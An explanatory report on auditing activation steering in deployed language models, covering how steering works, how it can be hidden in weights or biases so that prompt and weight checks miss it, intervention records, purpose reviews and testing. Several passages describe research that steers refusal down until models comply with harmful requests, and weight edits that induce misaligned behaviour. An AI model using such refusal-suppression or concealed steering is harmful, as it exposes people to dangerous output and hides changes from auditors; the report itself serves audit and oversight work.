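# Ethical auditing of activation steering in deployed AI systems

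## What activation steering is and what an audit of it would examine

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while the model is running. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them step by step to produce the next word. An engineer steers the model by adding a chosen pattern to the numbers partway through, or removing one, so that the answer is more polite, for example, or less likely to be a refusal. The stored model does not change, and the user sees only ordinary text. An audit of a product that uses steering would examine whether the steering does what the operator claims, what else it changes, and how it affects users.

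Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, trace activation steering to two earlier kinds of work. In image generators of the 2010s, researchers could change a facial expression by moving along one direction in the model's internal space. In a 2017 language model, a single unit controlled the sentiment of the text. At first researchers used these interventions mostly to learn what a model's internal numbers represented. More recently they have used them to change tone, truthfulness and safety behaviour.

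A hypothetical lender runs a support assistant on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Customers complain that its replies are curt, so the lender steers the model to sound warmer. Few people would object to warmth itself, but some of these customers are behind on their payments, and the same change might make the assistant vaguer about fees or more persuasive when it offers another loan.

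### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design in *Aggregate and conquer*. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers. Further layers then transform these lists, each working on the output of the one before it. A final readout step converts the last list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

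An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for a given token at a given layer. Each list contains thousands of numbers. The model computes an activation for every token at every layer, so even a short reply involves many of them.

Steering depends on the observation that models tend to represent concepts as directions in this space of numbers, which Ostermann and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis. They say steering can work even if concepts don't line up with directions exactly or everywhere, as long as there are enough places in the model where pushing along a direction changes the output predictably.

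### The steering equation

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, a is the steering strength, and h' is the activation passed to the next layer. The rest of the model then runs as usual on this slightly different input.

Engineers usually compute the vector by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts. The lender's engineers use the same customer messages in both sets, with warm replies in one and plain replies in the other. They run both sets through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average them within each set. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and the warm set averaged (1, 3, 0) and the plain set (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the plain mean from the warm mean gives v = (0, 2, −2). The first number is zero because the two means do not differ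 there.

A customer now asks about a late fee, and the model computes the activation h = (2, 1, 1). With a = 0.5, steering changes this to (2, 1, 1) + (0, 1, −1) = (2, 2, 0). With a = −0.5, the result would be (2, 0, 2), which would steer the model towards plainness. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference of means as the standard way to obtain a steering vector.

The subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets on average, including differences the engineers didn't intend. If the warm replies were also longer, or were the ones that granted the customer's request, then v partly represents length or granting requests as well. The example prompts are therefore as important to an auditor as the vector.

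*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives an example of the other choices. The researchers split 100 test items into two halves, one for building the vector and one for testing it. They took the mean difference at layer 40, scaled it to length one, and added it at every token position while the model wrote its answers. The model always chose the most probable next token, which removed chance, so any difference between two outputs came from the steering strength alone. As a control, they ran the model at strength zero to measure how far the copy used for steering had drifted from the one that produced the original responses.

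Researchers differ in where they intervene. Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer and every token. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026), the intervention applies at one layer, and only to the last token of the prompt. So a statement that a product "uses a warmth vector" leaves most of the intervention unspecified.

The choice of layers and strength can determine whether a steered model produces usable replies. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes how engineers at Ramp, a financial technology company, calibrated their public steering playground, Steer. They tested eight combinations of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts on the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, and had another language model grade the 1,280 outputs. Steering at five widely spaced layers produced no unusable replies even at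 the highest strength, 0.75, whereas steering at 19 adjacent layers in the middle and later part of the network made every reply unusable at strength 0.55. On an earlier, smaller model, steering strongly towards "pizza" could switch the reply into Mandarin halfway through. The test was small and no human graded the outputs, but grading errors are unlikely to account for differences this large.

### Variants of the basic operation

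Engineers can also remove a direction instead of adding one. They scale v to length one, measure how far the activation extends along it, and subtract that much of it. In the lender's example, removing the warmth direction from (2, 2, 0) gives back (2, 1, 1). Removing it from (2, 1, 1) changes nothing, because that activation has no extent along v. Addition, by contrast, shifts every activation, including those that were already warm enough. Removal could be used dangerously to suppress refusal, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. Ostermann and colleagues cite research in which refusal depended on a low-dimensional part of the activation space that steering could control.

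Another approach builds the vector from individual learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* selects the features whose activity differs most between a target language and a reference, keeps the size and sign of each difference, and converts the result into a steering vector.

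Features come with readable labels, which makes this variant attractive for auditing, but the labels can mislead. One experiment on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, used ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all seemed to concern blue, but closer inspection showed differences between them.

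Conditional steering adds a detector that controls when steering is applied. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a system that compares the model's activation on the incoming prompt with a stored "condition" vector and steers the reply only if the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold. A plain refusal vector had tended to make the model refuse everything, and the researchers wanted it to refuse only some topics.

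The strength can also adapt to the input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier at each layer to tell unwanted content from neutral content. Its output, a number g between 0 and 1, multiplies the push for each token. For a simple steering vector, this gives h' = h + a·g·v. If the lender's assistant used this method and g were 0.25 (again invented), the activation (2, 1, 1) would move only to (2, 1.25, 0.75).

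Fereidouni and colleagues narrow the intervention further by deciding separately for each number in the activation whether to change it. With a fixed limit on lost capability, their method reduced the share of toxic continuations produced by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from 6.52% to 0.48%. Adaptive strength alone reduced it only to 3.52%. Such selectivity avoids affecting unrelated answers, but it also makes the intervention harder to find, because a tester whose prompts never trigger the detector is in effect testing the unsteered model.

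### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Deployers have two more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting adds instructions, such as "be warm and patient", to the text the model receives. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the stored parameters that determine how it computes.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
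|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The input text | The weights | The activations during a run |
| Set-up cost | Writing and testing instructions | Training data, hardware and a training pipeline | A set of example prompts and some calibration; more for trained variants |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Restore a saved copy of the old weights | Set the strength to zero |
| Where the evidence lies | In the full prompt log | In the weights file | In the serving code and its settings |
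| Access needed | Text input | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations at run time |

Steering can take little computing time and data. "Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models", which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published in *Science* on 19 February 2026, describes a method that trains a pattern-finding algorithm, the recursive feature machine, on activations from prompts that do and do not involve a concept. For "conspiracy theorist", the team used 100 prompts of each kind, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. The study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, areas of expertise, favourite places and personas. Finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on a single A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training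 samples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

The same technique improved the translation of code from Python to C++. The researchers also used it to turn down the concept of refusal in a model, which then gave instructions for using cocaine. They observed that newer and larger models were more steerable, so the method may well become more effective as open-weight models improve.

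Steering isn't the better tool just because it takes few resources. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Steering Vector* that simple prompting often outperformed existing steering methods in large evaluations. They present their own, more elaborate method as the first learned one to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, a benchmark for such comparisons, based on results from two fairly small models. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that trained steering achieved accuracy within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. It covers a moderate set of tasks and mostly measures accuracy, with no comprehensive study of side effects. If one sentence in the prompt would have made the lender's assistant just as warm, an auditor has good reason to ask why the lender chose the method that is harder to see.

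Activation steering is harder to detect than prompting or fine-tuning because it normally changes neither the prompt nor the weights file. Users seldom see a deployer's prompt, but anyone with the complete request log can read it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so comparing the weights file with the original exposes it. An examiner could read every prompt, confirm that the weights match the public release, and still miss steering. However, adding the same vector at every token is mathematically the same as adding a constant to a layer's output, and an engineer could store that constant in the model file, where a comparison would reveal it.

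Prompts and steering are easier to reverse than fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues count this among steering's advantages, since an operator can apply, adjust or remove an intervention instantly. They also warn that this flexibility complicates attribution and accountability in deployed systems. The lender could change the steering strength from one day to the next, or use different strengths for different customers.

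### Who can steer, and who is known to

Steering requires access to the model's activations while it runs. The developer always has this access, and so does whoever hosts an open-weight model, whether that is the lender itself or a cloud company the lender pays. A customer who buys access to a closed model through an ordinary interface can only exchange text with it, and cannot steer it unless the provider supplies a control for doing so. The *Science* team faced this limit and, according to UC San Diego's account, could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

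The tools for steering open-weight models are free. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two open-source libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, and notes that they do not yet handle large models split across many processors. This limitation is an obstacle for a very large service but probably not for a mid-sized lender.

There is little public evidence that deployed systems use activation steering. The clearest case in a commercial product is Claude Fable 5. Its original documentation, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among possible safeguards that users would not see. Anthropic later replaced that arrangement with a fallback to another model.

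Most of the other known cases are demonstrations. Ramp's Steer lets visitors name a concept, choose a low, medium or strong setting and talk to the result, but ZenML describes it as an experimental project that earns no revenue. The public research site Neuronpedia (2026), in collaboration with Anthropic, lets visitors compare an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an "activation capped" version, which the site describes as less prone to harmful and sycophantic replies. Unlike the lender's customers, people who use either site go there to see the alteration, so they know they are talking to an altered model.

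Steering is also offered commercially. Rotascale advertises it through a programming interface for $200 a month at the lowest tier and $1,000 for production use, but it is unclear whether anyone is buying it. Rotascale also says the product works with "any model provider". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that steering requires access to a model's activations, unless Rotascale means only providers that expose them.

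Research papers do not show which deployed products use steering. Apple's involvement in the work on adaptive strength is not evidence that Apple steers any product. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes controlling deployed models as the main practical use of steering, but it identifies no product that uses it.

Nobody outside the companies concerned knows how many deployed assistants use steering. The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because a steered reply looks like any other and a company that hosts a model itself can add a steering vector without telling its users or the model's developer.

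### What an audit is, and its four questions

An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria. The examiners gather evidence and report their findings to someone who can act on them. An audit of steering examines the whole running product, with its vector, strength and conditions in place, because test results for the base model alone don't cover the system that the lender's customers use.

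An internal audit is done by people inside the developer or the deployer. They can usually inspect the serving code and the vectors, but they answer to an organisation with an interest in the result. A third-party auditor is independent of both, so it has less of that conflict, but it often has much less access, sometimes only to the product's inputs and outputs. If the lender buys its steering from a vendor and inspects the vendor's work, the inspection may be valuable, but it is not a third-party audit because the lender is the deployer.

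As of October 2026, there appears to be no published audit standard for steering. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) finds a similar gap in the research, which has focused on constructing steering signals and left open how to evaluate their reliability under deployment constraints. The four questions below are therefore a proposal inferred from how the technique works, and no law or industry standard prescribes them in this form.

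An audit would examine whether the steering works, because nothing justifies its risks if it doesn't deliver its stated benefit. The lender claims that steering makes its assistant warmer. To test this, an examiner would compare replies with the steering on and off, using the kinds of messages customers send, since a vector may fail, weaken or reverse on some inputs, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

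An audit would also examine what else steering changes. Ostermann and colleagues explain that side effects are likely because models often store several concepts in overlapping sets of numbers, so steering one concept can alter others. They also say that steering might circumvent or conflict with behaviour instilled in training. For the lender, this means testing behaviour with no obvious link to tone, such as whether the assistant still states the interest rate correctly, corrects a customer's mistaken belief about a due date, and declines to help with a fraudulent application.

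*Does the product treat users fairly, and do they know about the steering?* The steering could work exactly as designed, with no measurable side effects, and still be wrong. Suppose the lender applied the extra warmth only when a detector picked up anxiety about money, and the assistant then suggested refinancing. Even if every sentence were accurate, the lender would be using a customer's distress to time a softer sell. Disclosure matters because the customer cannot discover any of this from the conversation.

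An audit would examine who is responsible for the steering. A developer trained the model, perhaps without knowing that the lender exists. A vendor may have supplied the vector, a cloud company may run the servers, and someone in the lender's marketing department may have asked for warmer answers. Each of them can blame another. If a customer complains in March about an answer from January, someone at the lender must be able to determine which vector was in use that day, how strongly it was applied, who approved it, and who had the authority to switch it off.

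## Recording each intervention and reviewing its purpose

An audit of steering starts with a list of the interventions running in the product. It is possible that no single person knows about all of them. The lender's engineers may have added a warmth vector, while the cloud company that hosts the model, or a vendor that supplied part of the software, may apply another intervention.

To build the inventory, an engineer at the lender would read the serving code for any step that changes activations, and ask the host and the vendors in writing whether they have added one. The engineer would also compare the weights file with the public release, list any fine-tuned add-ons that load with it, and copy the standing instructions from the prompt. As a further check, the engineer could run the same prompts through the lender's service and a clean copy of the public model, compare the activations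 layer by layer, and inspect the first layer where they differ by more than rounding error. This check misses conditional steering if none of the prompts triggers the detector, so it can't replace reading the code.

Each intervention needs an intervention record, a written entry that would let a stranger identify the intervention, reproduce it and find the person responsible. No published standard appears to prescribe such a record for steering. The ten fields proposed below are based on how the technique works.

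### The fields of an intervention record

The record begins with the model version, because a steering vector is a direction in one model's activations and may have a different effect in another's. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that a direction controlling refusal carried over between English and Chinese within one model, but not reliably to a model of a different design. Two releases of the same model are much more alike than two models of different designs, but the lender still can't assume that last year's vector works in this year's release.

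The layers field should give the position inside the layer as well as the layer's number, because a steering vector added before the layer's feed-forward network passes through a nonlinear function that can weaken it, while one added after the network avoids that function.

The next two fields are the steering strength and a cryptographic hash of the vector. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. Without the hash, nobody can tell whether the file called "warmth-final" in March is the one that someone approved in January. Nobody can reconstruct the vector from its hash, so the lender must keep the file too.

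A strength value is hard to interpret without the vector it multiplies. The vector (0, 2, −2) at strength 0.5 and the vector (0, 4, −4) at strength 0.25 both add (0, 1, −1), so they are the same intervention with different hashes and strengths. Changing the strength can also change the kind of effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. The strength entry should therefore list any other vectors active at the same time.

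The data field records the example prompts and replies used to compute the vector, who wrote them and how the engineers chose them, so that an auditor can look for differences the engineers didn't intend.

The trigger condition field records whether the steering applies to every reply or only to replies on some topics, whether it applies to all customers or only some, and at which tokens it applies. For conditional steering, it also includes the detector and its threshold. Testers need this field to write prompts that switch the steering on.

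The purpose should be specific enough that a test could show the steering has failed. For example, "Make replies about payments sound warmer without changing what they state about fees" can be tested, while "Improve the customer experience" is too vague. The people affected include anyone who may experience different effects from the steering than the average user does, even if the deployer did not consider them.

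The owner is a named person with the authority to switch the steering off. On the expiry date the steering stops unless someone renews it. Without that date, a vector that engineers built to deal with a burst of complaints could stay in use after everyone who remembers its purpose has left. When a setting changes, the lender should add a new version of the record, keep the old one, and log the version number with every reply, so that someone investigating a complaint can find the settings used for that reply.

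### Steering inside the weights file

If the lender recorded only what its engineers call steering, it would miss interventions that do the same thing by another route. One line of algebra gives the simplest case. Many layers compute an output Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers that the layer always adds. Adding a steering vector to that output gives

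Wx + b + a·v = Wx + (b + a·v)

The left side is steering at run time, and the right side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. Suppose b = (1, 0, 0), a = 0.5 and v = (0, 2, −2). An engineer could store (1, 1, −1) as the new bias and delete the steering code, and every reply would stay the same. If the model has no bias at that point, as is common in open-weight models, the engineer would have to add one. The equality holds only if the steering applies at every token with the same strength, so a bias can't reproduce steering that starts only when the model begins its answer or that depends on a detector.

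Other edits to the weights can vary the strength with the context, as in a widely discussed experiment from November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to improve the mathematics of the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its weights, without training it. Qwen3.5-0.8B often gets stuck repeating the same lines of reasoning. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this "native" editing and predicted that language models would soon optimise network weights by reasoning about them.

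Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit was a form of activation steering. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructs the procedure. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. From these it computed a difference of means, the standard steering vector, then changed the last weight matrix of the feed-forward network in layers 15 and 19.

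The edit replaces W with W + vsᵀ. Here v is the steering vector, s is a second list with one number for each number in x, and vsᵀ is the table of every number in v multiplied by every number in s. The output becomes

(W + vsᵀ)x = Wx + (s·x)v

The dot product s·x, the sum of each number in s times its counterpart in x, replaces the steering strength a. For example, if s = (0.5, 0), the input (2, 4) gives a strength of 1 and the input (0, 4) gives 0. The strength therefore depends on the text the model is processing, even though the serving code contains no detector. Wang, Hsu and colleagues describe this as a special case of context-dependent steering in which the direction is fixed and the strength is linear in the current activations.

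One of them, Mikhail Belkin, also helped develop the steering method published in *Science*, so he has a professional interest in seeing the edit as steering. But anyone can check the algebra, and Barry had already derived the same form and concluded that a steering vector does the same job. The edit's direction also mattered. In trials on practice problems, edits along the loop direction raised accuracy from about 9% to between 33% and 55%, while an edit along a random direction raised it only to 12.5%.

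The experiment also illustrates why the record should include the source of the data used to build a direction. Wang, Hsu and colleagues found that a direction built from short synthetic texts worked substantially better than one built from the model's own output. Barry, who optimised the list s with a separate method, found a smaller gap on MATH-500, 51.7% against 47.8%.

The number of changed weights doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effect. Astra's edit changed 130,188 weights, and Barry obtained almost the same scores by changing about 16,300, so a rule that required records only for large edits would be easy to avoid. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the account RikiyaT offers the edited model in *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming* as an ordinary download that standard code can load. The model's name reveals the edit, but a company could rename a copy and run context-dependent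 steering without any steering code.

Fine-tuning can lead to the same result. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that had generalised surprisingly far beyond their fine-tuning data, and found that in many cases LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector. An engineer can also write a steering vector into such an add-on without training.

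*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes steering done entirely in the weights. The researchers fine-tune one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, take the difference between the two sets of weight changes, and add it to the model or subtract it. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a language model another model's weights, sixteen worked examples of a task and at most fifty trial runs, and asked it to write the task into those weights. The resulting edits worked as memory units that respond only in certain contexts, much like conditional steering.

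### Whether duties should follow the effect or the mechanism

These cases are a good reason to base the duty to keep records on a change's effect. A deployer would record any deliberate change that could alter what users receive, whether in the serving code, the weights or the prompt. If the duty depended on the mechanism, the lender could avoid it by moving a·v into a bias, and its customers would still get exactly the same replies.

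Deployers edit prompts constantly, so this duty would cover many trivial changes, and a ten-field record for a corrected typo would be excessive. A deployer could write one line for such changes and keep the full record for those that could affect tone, advice, refusals or the treatment of particular groups. Deciding which changes need the full record is harder, because nobody knows the full effect of a change before testing it. The decision therefore has to depend on what the change is meant to do and what it could plausibly do, both of which the owner can judge in advance.

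How steering is applied determines what evidence an auditor needs. An edit to the weights stays the same until someone replaces the file, so a hash of the deployed file and a deployment log establish what was running on a given day. Steering strength set at run time can change between messages, so only a log entry for each reply can record it. This distinction is an inference from the algebra, and the law may define modifying a model differently.

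### The purpose review

In a purpose review, people other than the engineers who built the intervention decide whether the deployer should use it at all. The review comes before testing because a test can show only whether steering achieves its aim, so a vector that reliably hurried indebted customers into new loans would pass. Reviewers also can't infer the aim from the technique. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* used the same method to reduce sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users) and to induce misaligned behaviour.

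The reviewers would first ask whose interest the steering serves. Warmth may spare customers a curt reply, reduce complaints and also sell more loans, and mixed motives are not wrong in themselves. It helps to consider what the lender would do if these interests conflicted. If the lender would switch the steering off once it pleased customers but sold fewer loans, its purpose is to sell loans, and the record should include that.

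They would also consider whether the people affected would accept the steering if they knew about it. To find out, they could show some of those people a plain one-sentence description that includes the trigger and any commercial aim. Few customers would mind "We make the assistant's replies friendlier," but many would mind "When you seem worried about money, we make the assistant friendlier and have it mention refinancing." The lender should include customers who are behind on their payments, since they have the most to lose and other customers may not share their objections.

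Acceptance is an imperfect test. People may approve of something in a survey but resent it when it happens to them. Some justified steering would also fail the test, because a person filing a fraudulent application is unlikely to accept steering that makes the assistant refuse to help. Reviewers should then be able to identify whom the steering protects, such as someone whose identity the applicant has stolen.

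Reviewers should also consider whether a more visible method, such as a prompt, would be enough. Goedecke, an engineer who has written about steering, thinks prompts can reproduce most of its gains more efficiently. That is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the benchmark results in which simple prompting often beat steering. Astra's edit is a clearer example. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), in an independent re-run the unedited model scored 44–52% on the same mathematics test with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. A documented setting thus achieved about as much as the edit, at least in mathematics. Before approving steering, reviewers should see the results of a serious attempt with a visible method.

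Steering needs reviewers from outside the company when it responds to a user's distress, illness or debt, or when it makes an assistant more persuasive about products its operator sells. In these cases the company gains if the user's judgement weakens, so its own reviewers have a conflict of interest. Steering that weakens refusals or honesty also needs outside review, because it can harm people who never use the product. A general change of tone usually doesn't need outside review.

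The ethical guidance in steering papers is much less specific, to judge by a few examples. Shnaidman and colleagues show how to suppress refusal and warn in one line that the paper contains potentially harmful text. That warning is for the paper's readers and doesn't protect people who later talk to a steered model. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) cite the need for safe deployment as motivation but measure control by how often a steered model complies with harmful requests. On one small model, that rate was 74.04% with their method, compared with 13.46% with an earlier one. In their abstract, they present the method as a framework for modifying behaviour but don't specify who should use it or for what. Hewitt offers more practical advice, urging safety practitioners to rely on strong evaluations, but evaluations don't show whether a purpose is acceptable.

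This generality is understandable, because researchers who publish a method can't know who will use it or on whom. For the same reason, even a careful ethics statement can't replace a review of a particular use.

### The lender's record

The lender's assistant answers questions about balances, fees, due dates and loans. About 40,000 customers use it each month, and 6,000 of them are behind on their payments. These figures and all the entries in the record below are invented.

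| Field | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Open-weight chat model with 32 layers, release 2.1; the weights file matches the public download |
| Layers | Layer 18, after the feed-forward network |
| Hash of the vector | 7c41…e09b; file kept in the model archive |
| Strength | 0.5, with a vector of length 8; no other vectors active |
| Data | 200 customer messages, each with a warm and a plain reply written by support staff |
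| Trigger condition | Every token of every reply; no detector |
| Purpose | Make replies sound warmer without changing what they state about fees, dates or loans |
| People affected | All customers who use the assistant, including those behind on their payments |
| Owner | Head of customer support, who can set the strength to zero |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 |

When filling in the data field, the engineers notice that in 130 of the 200 pairs, the warm reply waived a fee or granted more time, while the plain reply refused. The vector may therefore make the assistant more likely to grant requests, which could lead it to promise concessions that the lender won't honour. The engineers rewrite the pairs so that both replies in each pair reach the same decision, compute a new vector and enter its hash in a new version of the record.

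The reviewers then ask why a prompt wouldn't be enough. The engineers say they tried the instruction "be warm and patient", which helped in short chats but wore off in long ones. The reviewers accept this explanation and approve the warmth vector for testing.

The marketing department has asked for a second intervention. It would double the steering strength whenever a detector finds signs of money worries, and the assistant would then mention refinancing. This request needs its own record because the trigger, purpose and people affected are different. Because the intervention targets customers in distress, the reviewers refer it to an outside body and keep it switched off until that body reports.

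## Testing whether the steering does what is claimed

The lender's reviewers have approved the warmth vector for testing, and the engineers must now show that it makes replies warmer. Comparing a few steered replies with a few ordinary ones would not be enough, because the engineers may have picked favorable examples, and another vector or one sentence in the prompt might have had the same effect. The procedure below is a proposal that draws on recent research.

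### Stating the claim and fixing the pass criteria

A testable claim names the behaviour, the measure, the strength, the messages it covers and the comparison. The lender's claim might be that at strength 0.5, replies to payment questions score at least half a point higher on a five-point warmth scale than the same model's replies without steering. (This and all the lender's other numbers in this section are invented.)

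The claim must be about what the model writes. Engineers often choose a vector because it separates examples of a behaviour from counter-examples, assuming that a direction that detects a behaviour, such as warmth, will also produce it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in three models and across five concepts that detected a concept well but consistently pushed the model's behaviour the opposite way. A high detection score therefore does not show that the steering works.

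The engineers should write down the pass criteria before they see any results. Otherwise they can try several steering strengths, measures and groups of customers and report whichever combination looks best. The lender's criteria are that mean warmth rises by at least 0.5, that no more than 5% of replies become colder, that every reply finishes normally, and that steering beats a plain instruction in chats of more than ten turns. The last criterion tests the engineers' argument that a prompt loses its effect in long chats, which the reviewers accepted without data.

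The test also needs prompts that played no part in building or tuning the vector. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) split the examples of each behaviour into one set for building the vector, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final test. Raj froze the settings before the final test, so a failure there could not lead to a new choice. Across 109 frozen settings on four open-weight models, steering raised the probability of the intended multiple-choice answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the examples used to choose the settings and 12.4 on the final test examples.

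That close agreement holds only for unseen prompts of the same kind. Raj also built vectors for sycophancy from questions in one subject area and tested them in another. Nine cases showed a clear effect in the original area, and the median case kept less than half of that effect in the new one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) likewise reports uneven transfer between tasks. The lender's support staff wrote the 200 pairs behind the warmth vector, so more messages by the same staff would make the test too easy. The engineers should use real customer messages, with personal details removed.

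### Comparing replies prompt by prompt

In a paired test, the engineers run each held-out message with steering off and again with it on, keep everything else the same, and subtract one warmth score from the other. Pairing matters because a customer who says thank you gets a warmer reply than one who disputes a charge, with or without steering. The raters should see the replies in random order without knowing which ones were steered.

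The engineers should report how the changes are distributed as well as their mean. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 70 become warmer by 1.0 point and 30 become colder by 0.5. The mean change is

(70 × 1.0 − 30 × 0.5) / 100 = (70 − 15) / 100 = +0.55

This meets the lender's criterion for the mean, even though 30% of the replies became colder. If most of those 30 replies went to customers behind on their payments, the steering would be harming the group with the most to lose. The lender's limit on colder replies would catch the problem, and separate results for that group would show who was affected.

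*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) was an early study of such reversals. As Torop and colleagues summarise it, steering had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of examples in some combinations of model, dataset and layer. Later work linked these reversals mainly to vectors that separated the two kinds of example poorly, which suggested that a better vector would solve the problem. Torop and colleagues found inverted directions that separated the examples well, which weakens that explanation.

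A deployer also cannot overcome resistant prompts simply by raising the steering strength. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A much higher strength shifted the numerical score on almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) separately reports the share of answers that flip in the wrong direction, and auditors could ask for the same figure.

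### Testing every strength that customers will receive

A test of a steering vector at one strength may not apply at another. For example, Hewitt's vector from November 2026, found with an automatic search, steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was writing with negative sentiment.

For the lender, approval at strength 0.5 therefore does not cover strength 1.0. The marketing department's proposal would double the strength for customers who seem worried about money, and a test at 0.5 would provide no evidence about what those customers would receive. If the strength adapts to each message, the engineers should test several values across the range, including the maximum.

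The experiments prove that vectors with this strange property exist, but they don't show how common they are. Hewitt searched for such a vector, and a simple difference of means might never have the property. Hewitt's reply to this objection is that nobody has given a defensible definition of a "natural" vector that would exclude such cases.

Ordinary vectors provide milder evidence, however. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries using difference-of-means vectors. Their toxicity vector had almost no effect on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until the strength reached about 2, where toxic text appeared and quality collapsed. An engineer who tested only up to a strength of 1 would have concluded that the vector was harmless.

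A strength of 0.5 can also be a weak push in one model and a strong one in another, because activations differ in size between layers and models. Raj therefore reports the length of the push divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. The lender's vector has length 8, so at strength 0.5 the push has length 4. If activations at layer 18 have a typical length of 40, the relative strength is 10%. Auditors can compare this figure across layers and models, but it doesn't replace a test. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* adds that engineers may need to recalibrate the strength whenever they combine more traits, so adding another vector should trigger a new review of the approval.

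### Comparing the vector with random directions

Even a large, consistent effect may have little to do with the concept the engineers intended. Any strong enough disturbance changes a model's answers, and some of those changes will count as success by chance. Attribution specificity is the claim that an effect comes from the labelled direction rather than from disturbance in general or an accident in how the engineers built the vector.

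In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) designed an audit of this claim. They applied it to a vector intended to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model. They compared the vector with 960 control directions on 128 test items in which the model had to choose between two answers.

For a fair comparison, every direction must disturb the model to the same degree. Equal length doesn't guarantee this, because a model's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. For small pushes, the average divergence κ between the steered and unsteered models is approximately

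κ ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

Here c is the strength, v is the direction, and the matrix F describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small pushes in each direction. Using only neutral prompts unrelated to the test, Luo and colleagues adjusted c for every direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. For scale, shifting the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to about 71–29 gives a divergence of about 0.1.

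They used three families of controls, with 320 directions in each:

- **Fully random directions** test whether any push that disturbs the model this much would have the same effect.
- **Random directions among the eight along which activations vary most** test whether any push along the model's main lines of variation would do.
- **Shuffled directions** use the same example pairs as the real vector but swap the two sides of each pair at random. They test whether the effect depends on the labels or only on the method of construction.

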